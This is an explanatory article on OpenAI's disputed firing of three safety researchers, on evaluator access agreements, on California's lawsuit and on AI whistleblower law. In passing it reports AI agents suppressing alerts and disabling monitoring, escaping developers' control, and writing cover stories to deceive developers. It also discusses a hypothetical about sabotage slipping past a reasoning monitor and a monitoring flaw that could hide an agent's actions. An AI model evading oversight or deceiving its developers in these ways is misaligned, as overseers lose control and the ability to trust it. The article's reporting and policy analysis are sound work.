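Neither side has publicly disputed that OpenAI was investigating a leak, that Korbak's job included talking to METR, that some of the researchers used Signal, or that Wang could open the executive's inbox. All three had spoken openly about their fears while they worked at OpenAI. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

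Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) give more of the researchers' side. The main disagreements are these:

| Question | The researchers | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle sensitive information? | No. They shared nothing confidential, and Balesni removed sensitive details from what he sent | Yes, more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator. It has not said what the information was |
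| Were their outside contacts authorised? | Yes. They belonged to their jobs, and board members and executives knew | They handled information outside established procedures |
| Did the disappearing messages matter? | They are ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Was Wang's access to the email a reason? | OpenAI told her it was | The company had no problem with the access itself |
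| Why did OpenAI fire them? | Korbak and Balesni think it was for their work on safety | They broke clear policies. Raising concerns had nothing to do with it |

The answers about Wang are the hardest to reconcile. OpenAI may have objected to something she did with the email, or the person who fired her may have explained the decision badly. A changing reason can be a sign of pretext, but the company's reply is too short to show whether its reason changed.

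OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. This usually protects the employee, but here the employees want to know the reasons, and Balesni has invited the company to write to them directly, which it could do without telling the public anything. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may have become more cautious after Leopold Aschenbrenner's case in 2024, when telling him exactly why it was firing him made the company look worse.

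Because the messages disappeared, OpenAI can't use them to prove a leak and the researchers can't use them to disprove one. Someone who expects to need a defence would do better to keep a record. But if the messages had still been on the phones, OpenAI's security team could have read what employees had told someone investigating the company. Staff will tell an evaluator much less if they expect their managers to read the conversation.

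### What would show whether it was retaliation

OpenAI had already faced a similar dispute that year. In January it fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, whose team wrote the rules on how people could use its products. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and doubted that the company could keep that content away from teenagers. OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for discriminating against a male colleague. She denied the accusation, and the company said her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised.

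Wang wrote in October that she and her colleagues were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Several disputed dismissals look worse than one, but raising concerns is a large part of safety staff's work, so nearly any safety researcher OpenAI fires, for any reason, will have raised concerns recently. A better test for retaliation is whether the company treated its critics more harshly than other people who did the same things.

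The reactions of colleagues don't settle much either. thezvi observed soon afterwards that current OpenAI staff had not commented publicly on the dispute. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. The staff's silence fits that account, but they would also keep quiet if lawyers had told them to, or if they knew something that supported the company. Some former employees were openly suspicious. Girish Sastry, for example, wrote that OpenAI "throws around vague explanations" and expects people to forget. He was judging the company by its record, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence of what the three researchers did.

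Better evidence probably exists inside the company:

- OpenAI's rules on messaging apps and outside contacts as they stood that summer, and what it did about other people who broke them. If executives also used Signal with disappearing messages and kept their jobs, the messages are a poor explanation for the dismissals.
- The treatment of the other employees whom the security team called in. If some of them had handled information in the same way but had never criticised the company, and OpenAI kept them, that would point towards retaliation. If it had dismissed uncritical staff for the same conduct, that would point the other way.
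- The permission Balesni received to talk to Greenblatt, and the version of the proposal he sent.
- Messages between the people who decided on the dismissals, especially any from before the article of 1 September. Complaints that the three were a nuisance would look bad for OpenAI. A trail that led from the leak to specific documents would support it.

Identifying The Information's source would not fully explain the dismissals, because OpenAI accuses the three of mishandling information and has not publicly accused them of giving that story to a reporter. They could have broken a rule even if somebody else was the source. OpenAI could also have found a real violation and punished it more severely because it considered the people responsible troublesome. The question would then be whether OpenAI would have kept an equally careless employee who never complained.

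An independent lawyer could read the investigation file and report on these points without revealing any secrets. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which received the researchers' letter, could ask for such a review, but there is no public sign that it has.

### When the danger is in the design

A researcher can usually report how often safeguards failed without revealing a trade secret. This is harder when the danger comes from the model's architecture, its basic internal design, which may also be the company's most valuable asset.

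Suppose a company stages 100 attempts at sabotage by an AI model, and a monitor tries to catch them by reading the model's reasoning. The monitor catches 90 attempts when the model uses an old design and 55 when it uses a new one that writes down less of its reasoning. An employee could reveal those two numbers without explaining how the new design works. But if people also know that the new model is much more capable, she has told competitors that a less readable design can produce a better model, which may be what they most want to know. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly revealed the Manhattan Project's main secret, that an atomic bomb could be built.

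Competitors might then copy the approach, in which case the warning would have helped start the race that Pachocki said he feared. OpenAI therefore has a legitimate safety reason to keep such a design secret, as well as a commercial one. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more, and people inside the company may not know either.

Koch points out that OpenAI's own documentation describes Astra as harder to monitor. The company's researchers therefore had less left to disclose about that model than the secrecy around its design suggests. Outsiders can't learn from a published document whether OpenAI plans to go further with the next model or could still reverse the change.

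Balesni's proposal avoided some of this difficulty, because companies can discuss a rule against designs that hide a model's reasoning without describing their own designs. But the rule would be of limited use unless someone checked that companies follow it, and whoever checked would probably have to see the designs.

An outside evaluator is the obvious choice, but developers worry that its staff could take the design to a rival. Developers also have to trust the evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August that it had had two security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

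A company could show the design to one or two evaluators on its premises and let them publish the answer to a question agreed in advance, such as whether the new model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down than the old one. Competitors would still learn something from the answer, but much less than from a leak, and the public would not have to rely on the company's word.

### What evaluators may see and publish

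In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted the right only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

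On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's staff had begun receiving "employee-like access". A week later, METR and Redwood described a pilot they had run at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, separately from the Hugging Face inquiry. The terms appear in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

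| | METR at Anthropic, from October | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR staff with company computers and office space | One researcher from each group, with an escort on site |
| What they could see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Internal code, documents and some technical staff |
| What was off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anything beyond the agreed exercise |
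| What they could publish | Their findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no veto by Anthropic | A broad summary. OpenAI received the full 61-page report |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR may question them publicly | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose it |

Anthropic's terms are clearly better for the public, particularly on redactions. Readers who know that METR objects to a deletion can ask the company about it. Readers of the OpenAI summary could not count on METR to tell them that anything was missing. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the OpenAI pilot was a three-week trial that ended before Anthropic announced its agreement. METR had run a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. The OpenAI pilot was still useful, because the two researchers found several weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to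 watch its agents, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked.

Anthropic also told its employees that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, which is close to the clear rule that Korbak and his colleagues wanted from OpenAI. An Anthropic researcher with an alarming test result can now take it to METR without guessing whether she will be fired for it. But model architecture is an excluded category, so if she worried, as Balesni did, that a new design would hide a model's reasoning, she could tell METR about the effects but couldn't describe the design.

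Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the company's assessment of biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it may relax this requirement after the review. The companies also choose who evaluates them, which gives evaluators some reason not to offend them. More than 200 scientists and other researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent evaluations and protection against retaliation by the companies, RBC-Ukraine reported.

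OpenAI signed its own agreements for embedded evaluations with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praised the choice of partners but argued that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised in September. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messaging system and can talk only to certain staff. METR had asked for a broader investigation, but it will study how a model behaved during the company's largest training run of one kind. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

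All three dismissed researchers objected to these terms. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI, he watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised it publicly, and that nobody had a good answer.

Apollo's agreement is the most relevant to employees with a concern. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports but may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it about a problem only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

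That seems a reasonable way to handle one person's claim, which might be mistaken, and it lets an employee tell Apollo where to look. But her managers may be able to work out who spoke when Apollo asks them to confirm what she said. She would need a firm promise that OpenAI will not punish her, and the three dismissals, whatever the reasons for them, have made such promises harder to believe.

### California's lawsuit

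On the day OpenAI signed those agreements, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face breach. He accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its precautions. He wants a court to order the company to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on his claims yet. OpenAI said he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

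Part of Bonta's case concerns disclosure. His office says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents. He subpoenaed the company in September. In the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he dismisses the response as already public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and will continue to do so.

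Bonta also cites two of the company's own publications against it. The first, in October, reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The second, a research paper in November, found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Executives at other companies may conclude that it is safer to publish less. A court could reduce that danger by counting prompt disclosure in a company's favour.

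The lawsuit is about the breach and may not show why OpenAI fired the three researchers. But a state can demand records that an evaluator has to negotiate for, and can question people under oath. Korbak and Balesni worked on the Hugging Face investigation, so Bonta could call them as witnesses, as Mississippi called Jeffrey Wigand in its case against the tobacco companies.

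## What studies and laws show about relying on conscience

Most of the scientists who spoke out about weapons, tobacco or AI gave moral reasons for doing so. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) found the same among whistleblowers in many other fields. They drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of well-known whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project and one from Wikipedia. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and came from 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent one and a half to three hours on each case, reading interviews, press reports and academic work.

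At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) had a moral motive, and the evidence on the other four was unclear. Few acted from conscience alone. At least ten also held a grudge, and eight (27%) had some financial motive. This last figure is weak evidence of whether rewards work, because only four people reported through a legal process that could have paid them.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, most often harassment or dismissal, and at least four received death threats. The range reflects cases with missing evidence. About half damaged their careers. Half made their first report to someone outside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to an outsider. Jeffrey Wigand also went from internal to external reporting, first writing a memo to his company's president and later giving sworn evidence in a lawsuit.

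If 17 people in a perfectly random sample of 30 had suffered retaliation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 73%. But the limits on who could get into the sample are a bigger problem than its small size.

### People who stayed silent

Lists of notable whistleblowers leave out people who discovered a danger and told nobody. Suppose 1,000 employees each discover a serious danger, and 900 of them feel they ought to warn someone outside their company, but only 18 do. Anyone who studied those 18 would find that all of them had a moral motive, even though 98% of the people who felt they ought to speak said nothing.

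Now suppose that two of the other 100 employees also speak, for money or out of spite. Ninety per cent of the speakers would then have a moral motive, slightly more than Beri and Baker's 87%. But people with a moral motive would have been no more likely to speak than people without one, since 2% of each group spoke. Conscience probably does make some difference in practice, but a study of only people who spoke cannot show that it does.

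Beri and Baker acknowledge this gap. They collected what they could about colleagues who knew and kept quiet, but found too little to publish as data. They also warn that famous cases may be unusual in other ways. For example, only four of their whistleblowers sought anonymity, and people who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous.

When the US government surveyed its own employees in 1980, about 70% of those who had seen wrongdoing said they had not reported it. The most common reason was that they thought nothing would be done. Beri and Baker found the same doubt in at least 40% of their cases, even though the people in those cases did speak up.

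*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them. Journalists, auditors, regulators and others exposed the rest, although some employees must usually have known. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards.

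Health care differs from other industries in more than its rewards, and the sample excludes undiscovered frauds. But health-care workers are unlikely to be three times as conscientious as everyone else, so money is probably a large part of the explanation.

People who can claim a reward still tend to describe their motives as moral. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had brought fraud cases against drug companies and could claim 15 to 25% of what the government recovered. According to Beri and Baker, these people's top three motives were integrity, justice and altruism. They had an obvious reason to say so, but it may also be true. A reward can help people afford to do what they already think is right. Bringing these cases was hard on the interviewees, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

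People also overestimate how they would behave. In a 2005 meta-analysis, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran combined 26 samples covering more than 18,000 people. Personal qualities and circumstances were more strongly related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had reported it. If AI researchers told a pollster that they would certainly report a grave danger, we would not learn much about how many of them would.

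Comparable evidence about AI companies is scarce. More than 1,100 employees signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, but backing a government policy alongside hundreds of colleagues is much easier than reporting one's own employer. Companies could publish how many safety concerns their staff raise, as campaigners have asked, but those figures would leave out concerns that nobody raised. A useful survey would ask staff anonymously whether they had ever seen a danger that outsiders needed to know about, whom they told, and why they told no one else. The result would still be a rough estimate, because the most frightened employees might not answer and the most aggrieved would be keen to.

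### What California law covers

Whistleblower laws try to make speaking up less risky. Many of the people who build the most capable American models work in California, where two such laws overlap. The older one, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, applies to employees in every industry. It forbids employers to retaliate against an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, whether to the government or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. It does not cover contractors or reports of dangers that break no law.

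The newer law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have extra duties. An employee may not know whether her company is a frontier developer. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the most detailed analysis of these provisions, lists only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers as of that January.

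SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about it. Before SB 53, such a framework was usually just a promise. Now a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law, so the older statute protects any employee who reports it.

The law also protects reports of some dangers that break no law, but only for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this probably includes most staff who work on safety, though a court may have to decide. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and come from a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single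 incident. The risk must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model carries out a cyberattack, or commits a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

People disagree about whether the law protects a covered employee who reports a danger before anyone is hurt. In a comparison table, the San Francisco Public Press reported that it does not, although the newspaper's own article mentions an exception for predicted catastrophes. The table seems wrong, because the statute, as FindLaw prints it, protects someone who reports that a developer's activities "pose" a danger, and a danger exists before the harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, was not definite when the newspaper asked him, saying, "I think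 it would be before or after."

SB 53 offers surprisingly little to a researcher whose company is about to release a model that helps with attacks on electricity networks. She expects an attack to kill about fifty people, so the deaths and injuries together would probably meet the law's threshold. But SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and here human attackers would be directing it. The danger she found is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the law, regardless of how many people it might kill.

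Her best chance of protection is the company's framework. If the company has committed in it not to release a model whose safeguards fail this often, she can report a breach. But if the framework doesn't cover attacks directed by people, she may have no protection under either law.

### Whom she can tell, and what happens next

LawAI explains that SB 53 protects a covered employee who goes to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, but not one who goes to a newspaper or an outside evaluator such as METR. It also does not protect evaluators' own staff. The law would therefore not have settled whether the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October were free to talk to METR.

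Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must update the person who made the report every month and tell its board about the reports every quarter. This makes it harder for managers to suppress a complaint, but a researcher who reports a concern nine days before a model is released might get her first update after the release.

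An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and ask a court to stop it. Once she shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. This helps employees because, as Sayidali and colleagues point out, hardly anyone can prove that a dismissal was retaliation. The state's own penalty is much weaker. The Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, about what a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every ten minutes.

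Early drafts of the bill had broader protections, covering contractors, board members and corporate officers. In June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended clear whistleblower protections in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. But the San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines and left out contractors in early September, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote that the changes to the bill as a whole were meant to address opponents' concerns.

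### The European Union and Congress

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more people than California's law does. It covers contractors, former staff, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, along with relatives who might suffer because of a report. California's law doesn't cover relatives, which LawAI considers a real deterrent to reporting in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI.

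The AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to cover people who report breaches of the Act. This protection is due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool where people can report suspected breaches anonymously, in any official EU language, and receive replies. The directive can also protect people who disclose breaches publicly, in limited cases.

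The directive applies to breaches of EU law, so it has the same gap as California's older statute. But the gap is smaller in practice, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. METR (2026) describes the EU's code of practice as explaining how developers can comply, with a chapter on safety and security. A developer that released a model after 40 of 100 safeguard tests had failed might well be in breach. A researcher in San Francisco could tell the AI Office about it, but if she were fired for it, she probably couldn't count on European law to get her job back.

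In the United States, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give her more protection. Senator Charles Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that it would protect someone who reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the company to have broken another law. It would also cover security weaknesses that could let foreign countries steal a model. No contract could waive these rights, but disclosures to the press or a watchdog group would remain unprotected.

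Congress has not passed the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still described it as pending on 5 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, someone will have to reintroduce it.

Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft House bill from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. It would protect whistleblowers but would also, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models, which could include parts of SB 53. By the end of November, Trahan was reworking a bill she had written with Obernolte so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.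 Democrats will control both houses in the new Congress and seem eager to act on AI, but it is unclear what they will pass.

| | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom outside the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | Violations of law | Government and law enforcement | In force |
| SB 53's added protection | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Breaches of SB 53, and catastrophic dangers even if lawful | Attorney General or a federal authority | In force since January 2026 |
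| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and others | Breaches of the AI Act | National or EU authorities, and the public in limited cases | AI Act protection due from August 2026 |
| Federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | AI-related violations of federal law, security weaknesses, and substantial dangers even if lawful | Government officials | Pending in November 2026 |

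### When a danger breaks no law

Bullock and Arnold consider the most important part of the federal bill to be its protection for people who report dangers that are not illegal. Their example is a release much like the one in the electricity-network case. A prosecutor might find a crime to charge after a disaster, but beforehand nobody could be sure that the company had broken any law. Without that protection, an employee who reported the danger to the government in confidence might have no remedy if the company fired her.

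Trade-secret law adds to the risk for a researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that, since 2016, a federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The immunity covers only disclosures made to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher could therefore be sued over any secrets in her evidence, even if a whistleblower statute protected her job.

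Protection for such reports is common elsewhere. Illinois protects any employee who reports a good-faith belief that her employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. New York has a similar rule, which LawAI says covers significant harm to even one person. An employee in New York can therefore report a lawful danger to a single customer, while an AI safety researcher in California must consider whether the danger would kill or injure more than 50 people. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, reports that SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks for AI developers in both Illinois and New York.

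So existing law leaves the largest gap in protection where a danger breaks no law. Protection would not necessarily achieve the most there, though, because someone still has to act on the warning. LawAI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless a company has broken the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything.

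A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose protection raises the share of employees who report an illegal danger from 20% to 30%, and officials can stop 60% of the dangers they hear about. Officials would then stop 6 more dangers in every 100. For legal dangers, suppose protection raises reporting from 5% to 25%, but officials can stop only 10% of those reported. They would then stop 2 more in every 100. If the power to order a delay raised their success rate to 50%, the same increase in reporting would let them stop 10 more in every 100 instead of 2.

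The claim that protection matters most for dangers that break no law is therefore right only if the recipient can act on the report. Officials without legal power over the company could still warn the electricity companies or tell legislators that the law has a gap. But employees who expect their reports to be ignored will often stay silent, however well the law protects them.

### Paying people to report, or forcing them to

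A reward can leave a whistleblower better off than if she had kept quiet, while protection is only meant to leave her no worse off. The SEC, the American financial regulator, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025 that it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since 2012, an average of about $5 million each. Beri and Baker recommend a similar scheme for AI, perhaps with a larger share, since AI researchers may be giving up unusually well-paid careers.

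A reward paid as a share of the penalty can't help someone who reports a lawful danger, because there is no penalty to share. It would not help much with breaches of SB 53 either. The maximum penalty for violating its safety rules is $1 million, so a whistleblower would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked at least $1.7 million in equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI. California would need much larger fines to make such a reward persuasive. It could not raise the reward above the fine, because an employee and her company could then agree to break the law, pay the fine and split the difference.

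A third approach is to require disclosure, as SB 53 already does for companies. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The unnamed staff who said in November 2026 that unreleased models were writing cover stories may have been describing such an incident. If so, their companies may have had a legal duty to report it.

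None of these laws requires an individual employee to report a danger. With such a requirement, if fifty people knew about a flaw, none of them could safely leave the reporting to the others, and an employee could tell resentful colleagues that she had no choice. But staff afraid of prosecution would report almost anything, which could overwhelm regulators. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and critics say that only 30 to 50 people sift them, or at least 500 tips each. Staff would also have a reason to avoid learning test results. And after a disaster, a court might find it obvious that a junior employee should have foreseen it.

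It seems better to put the legal duty on the company, which has the records and the power to fix the problem. This also helps employees, because an employee who reveals that a company failed to make a legally required report is reporting a violation, which even California's older statute protects. Legislators could extend the duty from incidents to serious dangers that a company finds before release. The researcher who found the failing safeguards would then be reporting a violation if her company withheld the results.

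### Leaks, opportunism and crowding out

The strongest reason to limit protection is the risk of leaks. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let a company steal a rival's secrets by hiring its staff. It could also protect someone who published details that helped attackers. These are good arguments against protecting every online post, but much weaker ones against protecting a confidential report to an official. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the law exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. This protects the company's secrets and the employee, but the public may never learn what she reported.

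Protecting only reports made to officials has another drawback, because officials may lack the expertise to repeat a safety test. A government could approve a few outside evaluators to receive protected reports under the same secrecy rules as its own staff. An employee could then get her evidence checked without her job depending on whether her company had authorised the conversation.

Companies also fear opportunistic claims. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could file a safety complaint first and then call the dismissal retaliation. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that if the protections covered too many people, more of those people might use them unfairly. He is probably right, and a rule that makes the company prove its reasons makes such claims more worthwhile. But a company that records performance problems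 when they arise should usually be able to rebut these claims. Excluding contractors is a crude way to prevent abuse, because it also excludes people who have seen the test results. The law could instead require a report to identify a specific danger and describe what the person has seen of it.

Rewards could increase the number of false reports. Beri and Baker answer that the number matters less than how many lead to punishment. If officials often punished companies over false reports, a company would have less reason to obey the law, since it might be fined either way. An office with enough staff could reject most false reports, but the SEC's workload suggests that this is hard.

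Rules and payments could also crowd out conscience, so that people who would have spoken because it was right start asking what they will get for it. According to Beri and Baker, a 2023 review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting. Even if some moral motivation disappears, more people may speak in total, which is what matters to those at risk. A reward could still make a whistleblower less believable, as departing AI staff with valuable shares have found.

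Legal thresholds could do more damage than money. An employee who learns that the law protects warnings about more than 50 casualties may think that a danger to 40 people is not her concern. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) say a good law should require notices to employees. Such a notice could explain that the threshold determines when the law will protect her, and that a danger below it may still be worth reporting.
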